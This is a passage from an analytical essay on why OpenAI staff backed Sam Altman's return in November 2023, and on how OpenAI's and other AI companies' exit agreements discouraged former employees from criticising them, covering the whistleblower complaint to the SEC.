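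All of this reached the press through people close to the board. The Post relied on two anonymous people familiar with the directors' thinking, and Bloomberg relied on one, who may have been one of the Post's two. Anyone on the board's side had an interest in justifying an unpopular dismissal. OpenAI's spokesperson told Bloomberg that Altman was "open to different points of view" and cared for his team, and pointed out that the senior leadership had unanimously asked for him back.

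Toner gave a fuller account in May 2024, in an interview on the TED AI Show podcast. Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member* includes a transcript. She said that in October 2023 two executives had told the board about experiences with Altman that they "hadn't felt comfortable sharing before". They said they couldn't trust him and didn't believe he would change, and they sent screenshots and documents to support their claims. She said they had since tried to play down what they had told the board.

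She didn't name them, but several news reports pointed to Sutskever and to Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. In 2024 both distanced themselves from the dismissal. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show*, a detailed and fairly sceptical review of Toner's claims, collects their statements. Sutskever's lawyer said it was "categorically false" that Sutskever had approached the board. Murati's lawyer denied that she had gone to the board to get Altman fired. Murati told staff that directors had approached her for feedback, and that she had told them only what she had already told Altman.

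Sutskever and Toner both described Altman more harshly in May 2026, testifying in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk, a co-founder who now owns a rival company, wanted Altman removed from the leadership. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Sutskever confirmed writing a memo to the board in 2023 that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of pitting executives against one another. Toner testified that the decision to dismiss Altman began partly with concerns that Sutskever had confided. Altman told the court that he considered himself honest and trustworthy.

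Murati said in recorded testimony that Altman had been deceptive at times, had set executives against each other and had undermined her in her job, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). In 2024, when she still worked for him, she told staff that she and Altman had "a strong and productive partnership". By 2026 she had left and co-founded her own AI company.

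The change in tone could mean that she couldn't safely criticise her boss while she worked for him, but the different settings could also explain it. Few executives would attack their chief executive in a message to the whole staff, however secure they felt, and in 2026 she was answering lawyers' questions under oath. If she really had given Altman all her criticism directly, she was less afraid of him than Toner's account of the two executives suggests.

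### The argument over Toner's paper

In October 2023 Altman also tried to remove Toner from the board. She had co-written a research paper for policymakers that criticised OpenAI's approach to safety and was more favourable to its competitor Anthropic. The Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI at the time, and according to one of Bloomberg's sources, Altman worried that regulators would read criticism from a director as a sign of deeper problems.

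Bloomberg's sources said Altman then spoke to directors individually and misrepresented them to one another. He allegedly told some of them that McCauley had said, "Helen's obviously got to go," which McCauley disputed. OpenAI said this account "significantly differs from Sam's recollection". But during later talks about his return, Altman reportedly offered to apologise publicly for misrepresenting some directors' views.

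Toner has said that the press made too much of the paper, and that what mattered was Altman's lying to the other directors. She wasn't an employee, and a chief executive can reasonably object when a director criticises the company during an investigation. An employee who heard that Altman had tried to unseat a director over a research paper might well have concluded that criticism was dangerous. But few can have heard before the dismissal, because the first detailed reports came out afterwards. The incident therefore probably had little effect on who signed the letter.

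### From the dismissal to the return

The directors told almost nobody except their lawyers that they planned to dismiss Altman because, Toner said, they expected him to do everything he could to undermine them if he suspected anything. On Friday 17 November, Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo dismissed him and announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. They also removed Brockman from the board, and he quit the company. Murati became interim chief executive.

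On Saturday, the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told staff that the cause of Altman's firing was "a breakdown in communication". Altman later said at the World Economic Forum in Davos that some directors had already phoned him that morning about coming back. On Saturday night, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, most employees publicly declared their support for Altman and Brockman.

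McCauley later testified that after the dismissal she and other directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees and telling them, "There's been an evil coup." Piedmont Exedra, a local news site that covered the trial, reported her testimony. Her account was second-hand, and even if the calls took place, a dismissed chief executive is entitled to tell people he thinks his dismissal was unjust. Still, it suggests that employees heard Altman's side early and directly, while the board was telling them almost nothing.

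On Sunday night, the board appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch, as interim chief executive in place of Murati. Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest backer, promised to hire Altman, Brockman and any employees who wanted to follow them into a new research subsidiary, and offered to match their pay. This meant that employees who threatened to resign had another job to go to.

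The letter appeared on Monday. Tech Monitor reported that 505 of 700 employees had signed. *OpenAI staff threaten to quit in favor of Microsoft*, by Vance, Ludlow and Savov, gave a later count of about 600 out of roughly 770 employees. South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reported more than 700 signatures, and The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* reported that 747 employees had signed by the end of the day. If OpenAI had 770 employees throughout, the share who had signed rose from about 66% to 97%.

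The signatories wrote that the board had shown it "did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI". They complained that the board had never given written evidence for its allegations, despite many requests, and had told executives that OpenAI's destruction "would be consistent with the mission". They threatened to join Microsoft unless every director resigned, the board appointed two new independent directors, and Altman and Brockman returned.

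Murati's name came first on the list and Sutskever's soon after. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier, posted that he deeply regretted his part in it. People familiar with the matter said staff had pressed him all weekend to change his position.

The remaining directors were under pressure too. Toner said a lawyer for OpenAI told her she would breach her legal duties if she didn't resign at once, since Altman's dismissal might bring the company down. Robison (2023), in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*, reported that she called this an "intimidation tactic". Toner replied in effect that even OpenAI's destruction could fit its mission of making sure advanced AI benefits humanity.

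Altman returned on 22 November. Toner and McCauley left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and the former Salesforce executive Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers joined. Two weeks later, Sutskever posted that one lesson of the past month was that the phrase "the beatings will continue until morale improves" applied more often than it should. He deleted the post within hours and has not publicly explained whom he had in mind.

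### Toner's explanation

Transformer's summary of the interview says that Toner attributed the support for Altman to fear, but her answer in the transcript is more complicated. She began by saying that employees believed they had to choose between bringing Altman back, with no accountability and a board of his choosing, and seeing the company destroyed. She thought this made many people fall in line because they were about to make money from a share sale, loved their team, wanted to keep their jobs or cared about their work.

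She then said that the press had paid too little attention to "how scared people are to go against Sam". She said they had seen him retaliate against others or experienced it themselves. When colleagues began calling for his return, she said, people who had had "terrible experiences" with him found it hard to say so, because he might stay in power and make their lives miserable.

By Toner's account, fear kept some of Altman's critics from arguing against the letter. She said "a lot of people" went along because of money, attachment and the threat of collapse. She didn't say how many critics kept quiet out of fear, or that fear produced most of the signatures. Headlines about fear therefore overstate her claim.

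Helen Toner's account carries some weight because she had heard complaints to the board that few other people had. But she had also voted to dismiss Altman and lost her seat over it, so she would prefer an explanation of the letter that doesn't vindicate him. In the same interview, she said that Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman used to run, had fired him. Its co-founder Paul Graham denied this and said Y Combinator had asked Altman to choose between running it and running OpenAI. The Washington Post had reported that Altman's mentor asked him to leave, so she may have relied on the press.

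Taylor, by then OpenAI's chairman, replied that he was disappointed she "continues to revisit these issues". He pointed out that more than 95% of employees, including senior leaders, had asked for Altman's return. That doesn't answer her claim about retaliation, since frightened employees might also have signed, and he didn't otherwise respond to it.

*An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show* raises a better objection. Its author guesses that a journalist could find five or more employees at nearly any of the large American companies in the S&P 500 who would say anonymously that they were scared of their chief executive. If so, a few such complaints about Altman don't show that he is unusual.

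The guess may well be correct, but the comparison is weak. Companies in that index typically employ many thousands of people, while OpenAI had about 770, so five frightened employees would be a much larger share of its staff. The OpenAI employees also reportedly complained to the board, which is riskier than talking to a journalist who will keep their names secret.

The same review describes one statement as more worrying because its author signed it. Geoffrey Irving, a researcher who had worked for Altman for two years, wrote that Altman had always been nice to him but had lied to him on various occasions and had been "deceptive, manipulative, and worse to others", including Irving's close friends. Irving, who had left OpenAI by then, didn't describe any retaliation, so his statement supports the board's distrust of Altman more than Toner's claim about fear.

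### The WilmerHale review

In December 2023 the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including former directors and executives. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024.

WilmerHale found that the previous board dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors. It concluded that the directors were entitled to dismiss him, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that they had acted quickly, without warning the people most affected, holding a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. They had expected the dismissal to ease "internal management challenges" and hadn't foreseen that it would destabilise the company.

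The summary contains no finding on whether employees feared Altman or why they signed the letter, so it does little to rebut Toner's claim, although Taylor cited it in his reply to her. Toner and McCauley complained in *The Economist* that OpenAI had not shown the full report to employees, the press or the public. Companies often keep such reports private, but Taylor and Summers, who oversaw this review, had joined the board under the agreement that brought Altman back, and outsiders can't check what they left out of the summary.

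The review supports the staff's complaint about the board's conduct. Even someone who had never met Altman could object to a board that dismissed a chief executive without a full inquiry and then wouldn't explain why.

### The share sale

When the board dismissed Altman, the investment firm Thrive Capital, and possibly others, had offered to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The sale was due to close in early December, and the buyers had not yet sent the money. Fortune (2023) judged the deal "as good as dead" without Altman. Zeff (2024), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman created a culture of 'psychological abuse'*, took the proceeds of this sale to be the money Toner had in mind.

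Altman instead said that employees' willingness to risk their equity showed how committed they were to OpenAI's mission. *Sam Altman admits being pushed out of OpenAI was ‘wild’* (Pringle, 2024) quotes him telling an audience at Davos in January 2024 that a mass resignation "would have torched everyone's equity", which he said was the great majority of many employees' wealth.

His argument works only if signing the letter put the equity at risk. Suppose, using invented figures, that an engineer hoped to sell $2 million of shares and that the sale would go ahead only if Altman returned. If Altman's chance of returning was 30% without a letter and 80% with one that nearly everybody signed, the letter raised the expected value of her sale from $600,000 to $1.6 million. She would have lost the money by leaving, but if the board refused to give way, the sale would not have happened anyway. So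 employees who cared only about money had good reason to threaten to leave.

Money explains the first few hundred signatures better than the last few. Once 700 people had signed, one more name could hardly have changed the board's mind, and an employee would get to sell her shares whether or not she signed. Someone who signed that late probably agreed with the letter or didn't want to be one of the few who hadn't signed.

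Money also can't have influenced every employee equally. If OpenAI's equity awards had the usual one-year cliff, employees who had joined in the past year had no vested shares to sell in December. They may have cared about their shares' future value, but they had less to lose from a cancelled sale than colleagues who had been there for years.

### Collapse, loyalty and anger

Employees had reason to think OpenAI might not survive. Investors were considering legal action, customers were talking to competitors, and rivals were trying to hire the staff. The new chief executive was the third in three days. According to the signatories, the board had said that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with its mission.

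The letter made OpenAI's collapse more likely, because a company can survive losing its chief executive but would be unlikely to survive losing 700 of its 770 employees. Once 500 had signed, even an employee who thought the board was right had to consider what would be left of OpenAI if the others quit. According to the review of Toner's interview, employees seem to have faced a choice between Altman and collapse mainly because so many of them were threatening to quit. Each new signature gave the remaining employees another reason to sign, even if none of them feared or admired Altman.

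Some of the support surely came from loyalty. Most employees backed Altman publicly on Saturday night, before Microsoft had promised them jobs. At Davos, Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, said that employees had pressed for his return because they believed it was the right thing. She worked for Altman and was sitting beside him, but nothing in the record suggests that she was wrong about all of them. The Post, whose account of the complaints came from people close to the board that had dismissed him, also mentions that some staff were devoted to him.

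The letter, however, is mainly about the way the board dismissed Altman, the board's failure to produce evidence and its competence. It contains very little about Altman himself, with no praise of his honesty or management and no claim that the board's suspicions were false. Bloomberg likewise linked the signatures to "the absence of a clear explanation". *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises a similar account from a book about OpenAI by *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey, in which the directors came to distrust Altman but failed to persuade executives and employees that he should go.

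An employee could doubt Altman's honesty and still sincerely believe that the board had behaved badly and that OpenAI needed him back. She could then have endorsed nearly every line of the letter without hiding her real views.

Not everyone at OpenAI welcomed the result, and a count of signatures doesn't show worries about it. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI at the time, testified in 2026 that she had worried after Altman's return because the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones. Musk's lawyers called her as a witness, and she was describing her reaction to the new board rather than any fear of Altman.

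### Telling the explanations apart

These explanations predict somewhat different things.

| If employees mainly… | One would expect… | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| feared Altman | little open support until he looked likely to return | Most backed him publicly on Saturday, though talks about his return had begun that morning |
| wanted to sell their shares | weaker support among those with nothing to sell | 97% signed, probably including many recent hires |
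| feared that OpenAI would collapse | signatures even from people who distrusted Altman | Murati and Sutskever both signed |
| were loyal to Altman | early support and a willingness to follow him | The support came early, but the board gave way before anyone had to follow him to Microsoft |
| were angry with the board | a letter about the board's conduct | Most of the letter is about the board's conduct |

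Fear alone does not easily explain Saturday's public messages of support. Altman had no formal power over anyone that night, and a frightened employee could have kept quiet and hoped he stayed away. But he was already negotiating his return, and a wave of public messages can put pressure on people just as a list of names can.

By Monday, an employee who feared Altman had more reason to sign the letter. If it worked, he would run OpenAI again, and if it failed, most of her colleagues might follow him to Microsoft, so she would probably have to work for him again to stay with her team. Salesforce's chief executive was offering to match OpenAI researchers' salaries, and the start-up Inflection was also recruiting, but by leaving she would have lost her chance to sell OpenAI shares.

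Murati and Sutskever are the most useful test cases, because both had criticised Altman to the board and both signed. If fear of retaliation made people sign, it should have affected these two. Sutskever testified that he signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed. Murati testified that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive despite her criticisms of him, and that OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". Both had left OpenAI by the time they testified and depended on Altman much less than in 2023.

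As far as the court reports show, neither told the jury that they had signed out of fear of Altman. People don't always recognise or admit that they acted out of fear, and two executives at the centre of the crisis may have had different reasons for signing than an engineer who heard about it on social media. Still, both distrusted Altman, and their sworn testimony supports fear of collapse, rather than fear of retaliation, as the explanation.

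The clearest evidence of pressure on ordinary employees comes from anonymous posts. The Post found people identified as current OpenAI staff who described intense peer pressure to sign. Their accounts appeared on social media, in news reports and on Blind, an app that requires users to register with a work email address. There is no way of knowing how many people felt this pressure. Colleagues who stood to lose a share sale, or who feared for the company, had their own reasons to press anyone who hadn't signed, so the pressure could have arisen without any threat from Altman.

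If no more than half of OpenAI's 770 employees agreed with the letter, at least 362 people signed it against their own view, which is nearly half of all the signers. A handful of anonymous posts is too little evidence for that. Even if all 242 people who signed after the first published count did so only under pressure, the 505 earlier signers would still make up about two thirds of the company. Some of the early signers may have felt pressure too, while some of the late ones may have been delayed by travel in the week of Thanksgiving.

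Neither calculation shows what anyone privately thought, and OpenAI never held a secret ballot. Nobody seems to have publicly traced what happened to the 23 or so employees who didn't sign. If they had kept their jobs and standing, the fear would look exaggerated, but if several had soon been pushed out, Toner's account would look much stronger.

The evidence of fear is stronger for the few people who complained to the board. Two news organisations reported their fear within weeks of the dismissal, and Toner's later account is consistent with those reports, although all three may rely on the same few people. It is fairly likely that some of these employees were afraid of Altman. It is less clear whether he had retaliated against anyone, because the public evidence describes only one incident in any detail and does not name the employee.

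Fear of retaliation may also have helped produce the letter indirectly. The board's most persuasive evidence probably came from employees who didn't want Altman to learn that they had talked. The directors couldn't easily publish it without exposing them, and Bloomberg reported that the board declined to elaborate on its reasons, citing the investigation. Hundreds of employees were angry that Altman had been dismissed without explanation. If the board stayed silent partly to protect its sources, the fear of a few employees could have contributed to the letter's 747 signatures even if none of the signers were afraid.

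## How did exit agreements keep departing staff from criticising AI companies?

Until May 2024, people who left OpenAI gave the public few reasons for going. William Saunders, a safety researcher there, resigned that February and answered "no comment" when asked why, according to the blog post *OpenAI Exodus*. Jan Leike, who co-led his team, announced his own departure in May with the words "I resigned". He explained a few days later that he thought OpenAI had moved away from a culture focused on safety.

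In *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Vox, 17 May), Piper (2024) reported that former OpenAI employees stayed quiet partly because the company had been asking departing staff to promise never to criticise it. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned.

### The papers

The central document was a *general release*. An employee who signs one gives up the right to sue over things that happened at work, such as unpaid wages or discrimination. Employers usually pay for this with severance, extra money that the employee wouldn't otherwise receive. OpenAI used equity that the employee already had. Piper's first article and a follow-up five days later, based on hundreds of pages of leaked documents, describe the process:

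1. The departing employee received a set of termination papers. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the offer expired after seven days.
2. By signing, the employee promised not to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their life.
3. The employee also promised not to reveal that the agreement existed.
4. In return, the employee kept their vested equity. Under a separation letter, anyone who didn't sign a release within 60 days would lose it.
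5. An employee who signed and then broke the agreement could lose the equity too.

When one employee asked for another week to review the papers, an OpenAI representative insisted on the seven-day deadline. A second employee asked for two more weeks and got a warning that not signing "could impact your equity". A week is little time to find a lawyer, let alone decide whether to make a lifelong promise to keep millions of dollars. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that a threat to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

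*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, dates the ban on criticism to 2017 or earlier. It also claims that signers took on unlimited personal liability for financial or reputational harm they later caused the company. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the threat to departing staff's equity went back to 2019. Both dates may be right, since OpenAI was purely a nonprofit with no equity until 2019.

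The secrecy term made the ban on criticism more effective. Someone who had signed couldn't warn a friend about to join OpenAI, and current staff generally didn't see the exit agreement until they left. Former employees couldn't easily share their experiences either, so someone afraid to refuse had no good way to find out what had happened to people who had refused.

The agreements also distorted what outsiders heard, because they barred criticism but not praise. Suppose twenty people leave a company in a year, twelve of them content and eight alarmed, and all of them sign. If the twelve praise the company publicly and the eight keep to the agreement, outsiders will hear twelve favourable accounts and no critical ones.

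Some signers went on to jobs in which the public relied on their judgement of OpenAI. A prediction market page, *Which of the names below will I receive significant evidence are NOT*, quotes a comment, apparently by Beth Barnes, that she had signed the secret release when she left OpenAI. Barnes founded METR, which evaluates OpenAI's models. Until the news broke, readers of an evaluation had no way of knowing that such a promise might exist. This doesn't mean the agreement influenced her work, and some signers may not have noticed the clause. Geoffrey Irving, who later called Altman deceptive, reportedly never received such an offer.

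### Units that were hard to sell

At the time, OpenAI's staff held *profit participation units* rather than ordinary shares. These units entitled them to part of the company's future profits. OpenAI was losing money, so a unit was worth only what an investor would pay in the hope of those profits. In practice, staff could sell their units only in a tender offer, and OpenAI decided when to hold one and who could take part.

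OpenAI could also threaten to stop departing staff from selling their equity. One departing employee refused to sign the first agreement and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then warned him in new papers that he would not be "eligible to participate in future tender events" unless he signed. He would have kept his units, so OpenAI could still have said that it had never taken back anyone's equity, but he might have waited many years to get any money for them.

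Piper also found that the incorporation documents of the company that held OpenAI's equity gave OpenAI absolute discretion over who could sell in a tender offer. OpenAI could also reduce to zero the vested units of any employee it dismissed. That employee might have kept nothing, whereas people dismissed from most technology companies keep all their vested equity. Employees therefore had a reason to be careful about criticising the company long before they thought of leaving.

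### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached *artificial general intelligence* (AI that is generally smarter than people). He had nearly $2 million in vested equity, which *OpenAI Exodus* puts at 85% of his family's net worth. He had three options:

| Choice | Could he criticise OpenAI? | What would happen to his equity under the papers? |
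|---|---|---|
| Sign and keep the promise | No, for life | He would keep it |
| Sign and break the promise | Only in breach of contract | He could lose it |
| Refuse to sign | Yes, without revealing confidential information | He could lose it |

He refused to sign, but this only freed him to give his opinion of OpenAI and to talk about the agreement. He couldn't say everything he knew, because the confidentiality obligations he had accepted when he joined still applied. The agreement's secrecy term bound only people who signed, so the few who refused were the only former employees who could safely describe it.

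The threat could work even on someone who thought OpenAI would probably never carry it out. If Kokotajlo's equity was worth $2 million and made up 85% of his family's wealth, they had about $350,000 besides. If he saw a 10% chance that refusing to sign would cost him the equity, his expected loss from refusing would be $200,000. But if every halving of his wealth would hurt him equally, as in Ines's case, he would have paid up to about $407,000 to avoid the risk. Someone in his position who valued the freedom to criticise OpenAI at $300,000 would therefore have signed.

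If everyone who leaves in this position signs, the company never has to cancel anyone's equity and can truthfully say that it never has. After Piper's first article appeared, OpenAI told her that it had never cancelled anyone's equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Sources close to the company told Piper that this was a change from the policy as they had understood it. When she asked the spokesperson whether it was a change, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

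If OpenAI's statement is accurate, none of the people who refused had lost their vested units by then, and Kokotajlo gave up money he could have kept. But he had no way of knowing this when he refused, and the threat had already affected the people who signed, who didn't know it either.

### What Altman knew

On 18 May, Altman acknowledged that OpenAI's exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity. He wrote that the company had never used the provision and that it should never have been there. He also wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have," and said this was one of the few times he had been truly embarrassed running OpenAI.

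Four days later, Vox published documents that cast doubt on this. Altman had signed the incorporation documents in April 2023. Kwon and the vice president of people, Diane Yoon, had signed a separation letter that threatened vested units, and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the agreement that banned criticism. Gizmodo wrote that the documents suggested Altman knew about the clauses. Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses could have got into the incorporation documents without his knowledge, but OpenAI didn't answer directly.

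Altman's signature shows only that he had the chance to know about the threat and was formally responsible for it, since chief executives sign long legal documents that they haven't read closely. Kwon's message to staff makes it less likely that the whole leadership was unaware. He wrote that the team had caught the problem about a month earlier, so some people at OpenAI knew for weeks before the press did, and he took the blame for not catching it sooner. Whatever the executives knew, the employees who sent out the papers were using the threat that spring.

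Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, has since gone further. In a court declaration reported by Fortune (2025), he called Altman "a person of low integrity" who had lied directly to employees about how much he knew about OpenAI's practices and how involved he was in them. Markov now works at Anthropic, a competitor, and made the declaration for a brief in Musk's lawsuit. This is one person's allegation, though he made it to a court under his own name.

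### What OpenAI gave up

Within a week of the first article, OpenAI said it was removing non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and releasing former employees from the ones they had signed. It also wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled anyone's vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed. This promise went much further than Altman's apology, and it should also have protected Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign.

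The release excluded employees whose non-disparagement agreements were mutual, meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them. It is unclear how many people this exception covered. Employees usually need some bargaining power to get a mutual agreement, so the exception may have applied mostly to senior people, whose opinion of the company's leaders would be especially informative.

*OpenAI Fallout*, a blog post from the same month, cited Bloomberg's confirmation that OpenAI had promised to release all employees from one-sided agreements. A commenter replied that OpenAI hadn't said "all" and speculated that it might have written to only some of them. The commenter had seen no confirmation that everyone received the message, and pointed out that anyone still bound by the agreement could not say so. OpenAI later stated that it had voided the provisions "for all current and former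 employees".

Tender offers were a more serious gap. *OpenAI Exodus* had called for a written promise that all former employees could sell in every future offer. OpenAI told Vox only that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that it didn't expect this to change. In July 2024, five senators led by Brian Schatz asked in their *Letter to OpenAI* whether the company would give up other ways of penalising critics, such as excluding them from tender offers. OpenAI replied that it would not cancel vested equity, which did not address their question.

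Perhaps the simplest explanation is that OpenAI had other reasons for keeping its discretion over who could sell shares and didn't plan to punish anyone. Excluding a known critic after the controversy over its exit agreements would have looked terrible. In August 2026, OpenAI bought shares from both former and current employees, so it clearly wasn't excluding former staff in general. But someone deciding in 2024 whether to criticise OpenAI could only expect to be included, which was much less reassuring than the one-sentence promise the company could have made.

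### The complaint to the SEC

The exit papers mostly affected what former staff could say in public. In June 2024, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that OpenAI's agreements also restricted what employees could tell the government. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* describes them as "one or more" anonymous people, so there may have been only one. Their lawyer, Stephen Kohn, followed the complaint with a letter to the SEC's chair on 1 July. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Press Release SEC AI Whistleblower Complaint* (2024) counts at least four alleged violations in the company's agreements:

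- The ban on disparagement had no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
- Employees needed OpenAI's consent before they could give confidential information to federal authorities.
- They had to keep the agreements themselves confidential.
- They had to give up the rewards that Congress had created for whistleblowers.

The consent requirement is probably the worst of these terms for a frightened employee. To get consent, she has to tell her employer that she wants to report something to the government, and the employer can then refuse or remember that she asked. Giving up the whistleblower reward also removes one of the few incentives that might make the risk worth taking.

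Kohn wanted the SEC to examine every OpenAI employment, severance and investor contract with a non-disclosure clause, fine the company for each improper agreement, and make it inform past and current staff of their rights. According to The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* (2024), OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make reports for which the law forbids punishment. It also said it had already removed the non-disparagement terms from its departure process.

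Removing those terms answered the first complaint but did not settle what employees' other contracts required. A policy that allows reports to the government is of limited use if an employee's contract appears to forbid them, because she would have to guess which one a court would follow. A company may also be penalised even if it corrects its contracts. Kohn pointed out in the letter that in 2015 the SEC had punished KBR, an engineering company, over its confidentiality agreements even though KBR had agreed to change them.

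Charles Grassley, a Republican senator who has campaigned for whistleblowers for years, wrote to Altman on 1 August 2024 and requested answers within two weeks (Grassley, 2024). He asked whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms and whether he could see the new versions. He also asked how many employees had sought permission since 2023 to give information to federal authorities, whether OpenAI had let them, and how many times the SEC had investigated the company.

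The second question was clever because any refusal would have been direct evidence that OpenAI had used its power over disclosures. But a low number of requests could have meant either that few employees had anything to report or that few dared to ask.

OpenAI's spokesperson responded that the company protected the right to raise issues with any government agency and had updated its documents. Altman wrote on X that OpenAI wanted current and former employees to "feel comfortable" raising concerns, and repeated that the company had never used its right to cancel vested equity. Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024) reported that Senator Grassley's staff had also asked for the agreements but had not yet received them.

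Kohn said that the SEC had responded to the complaint, but the agency wouldn't comment to the Post. Since then, neither an SEC penalty against OpenAI over these agreements nor a full written answer to Grassley appears to have become public. The allegation that the agreements were illegal therefore remains unproven. Their existence and much of their wording are well established, because OpenAI apologised for some of the terms and voided them.

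### Anthropic's severance terms

Several of Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and the company presents itself as the more cautious of the two. In mid-2024, a LessWrong commenter, citing private information, wrote that Anthropic had also asked at least one employee to sign a non-disparagement agreement and keep it secret. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that the company had included non-disparagement terms by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He wrote that this routine use conflicted with Anthropic's mission and that the company had been removing the terms since 1 June.

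He also wrote that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and that Anthropic regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" on this point. A former employee who had left in 2022 replied that his own agreement had explicitly barred him from discussing its terms or its existence. McCandlish then clarified that Anthropic was claiming only that everyone could now talk about having signed a non-disparagement agreement, not that it had never offered a confidential one. The former employee said that Anthropic had since released him from the whole agreement.

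Anthropic's agreements were about as secretive as OpenAI's, but refusing to sign meant giving up much less money. McCandlish said that Anthropic had never tied these terms to vested equity, and none of the former employees in the discussion contradicted him. Someone who turned down a severance agreement would have lost perhaps a few months' extra pay. Another former employee, who left in 2023, said he had received no such offer, so the terms don't seem to have applied to everyone who left.

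Critics also asked why Anthropic had waited for a forum argument to disclose this instead of doing so when the OpenAI story broke. The complaint is reasonable, because a former employee who thinks she is bound to secrecy stays silent until somebody tells her otherwise. Anthropic took at least a month after it began changing the contracts to announce that such employees were free to speak.

Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, lost his equity under the ordinary rules for anyone who leaves early. Headlines described him as giving it up, but he had been there four months and told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that staff had to stay for six before any stock vested. Kokotajlo, by contrast, had already earned the equity he was prepared to lose. Coxon presented leaving early as a way to avoid a conflict of interest, saying he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's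 valuation. He didn't claim that Anthropic had threatened him. He still held equity in OpenAI, where he had worked before.

### Enforcement at Meta, and silence elsewhere

OpenAI apparently never enforced its ban against anyone, but Meta enforced one against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Facebook. She had signed a severance agreement with a non-disparagement clause when she left in 2017. In March 2025 she published *Careless People*, a memoir mostly about Meta's social media business, in which she accused senior executives of misconduct, including sexual harassment. Meta called the book false and defamatory, and said it had dismissed her for poor performance and toxic behaviour.

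Meta took her to arbitration, a private procedure that replaces a court case. An emergency arbitrator found that Meta was likely to succeed under the contract and ordered her to stop promoting the book and disparaging the company. The arbitrator did not decide whether the book was true, and a non-disparagement agreement can bar even true criticism.

The order didn't bind Wynn-Williams's publisher, and her book became a bestseller, quite possibly helped by the dispute. She also testified before a Senate subcommittee in April 2025. But Louise Haigh, a British member of parliament, told the House of Commons that September that Wynn-Williams faced a penalty of $50,000 for each breach and was close to bankruptcy. Meta said it had not made her pay anything. Former employees of other companies could conclude that breaking a clause they signed eight years earlier may still be expensive, even if their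 book sells well.

Much less is public about exit terms at Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Chris Baker, a San Francisco lawyer, told The Washington Post that he had won a $27 million settlement for Google employees in December 2023, over claims that the company's confidentiality agreements blocked whistleblowing. The settlement did not establish that the claims were true, and the case concerned confidentiality rather than a ban on criticism. The lack of news about the other companies is weak evidence that their terms are milder, because OpenAI's agreements stayed out of the press for years.

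### What companies gain from these terms

Non-disparagement clauses are also common outside AI. Shen (2024), an employment lawyer who opposes them, writes that they have been standard in separation agreements for years. Employers have fair reasons to want them. A dismissed employee may have an incomplete or warped idea of why she lost her job, and the company may be unable to correct her in public without exposing a colleague's complaint or risking a lawsuit. A severance agreement lets both sides end the dispute. Keeping the severance amount secret also helps prevent the next person from demanding the same.

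This is a decent argument for a clause that someone accepts for extra money during a real dispute, but it does little to justify OpenAI's version, which applied to people who had no dispute with the company and were offered only what they already owned.

Companies also need to protect secrets, and in AI this is a serious concern. An NDA can do that without any ban on criticism, as a few statements by a former employee of the invented company Halden show:

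| Statement | Does it break an NDA? | Does it break a non-disparagement agreement? |
|---|---|---|
| "Halden's new training method works like this…" | Yes | No |
| "Halden's models are excellent, and here are the unpublished test results" | Yes | No |
| "Halden hid a failed test, and here are the results" | Yes | Yes |
| "Halden's published safety plan is reckless" | No | Yes |

The ban on criticism doesn't restrict the first two statements, even though a competitor would want the training method. An NDA already covers the third. The ban adds a restriction only on the last statement, which contains no secret.

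A company that wants protection from lies can already sue for defamation over false and damaging claims of fact, but such suits are slow and expensive, and the company may have to air the whole matter in court. A contract that bans all criticism is cheaper to enforce because nobody has to establish what is true. The employer gains this advantage by banning accurate warnings along with false ones. People outside the contract also lose information, as job seekers did when NDAs kept critical reviews off Glassdoor.

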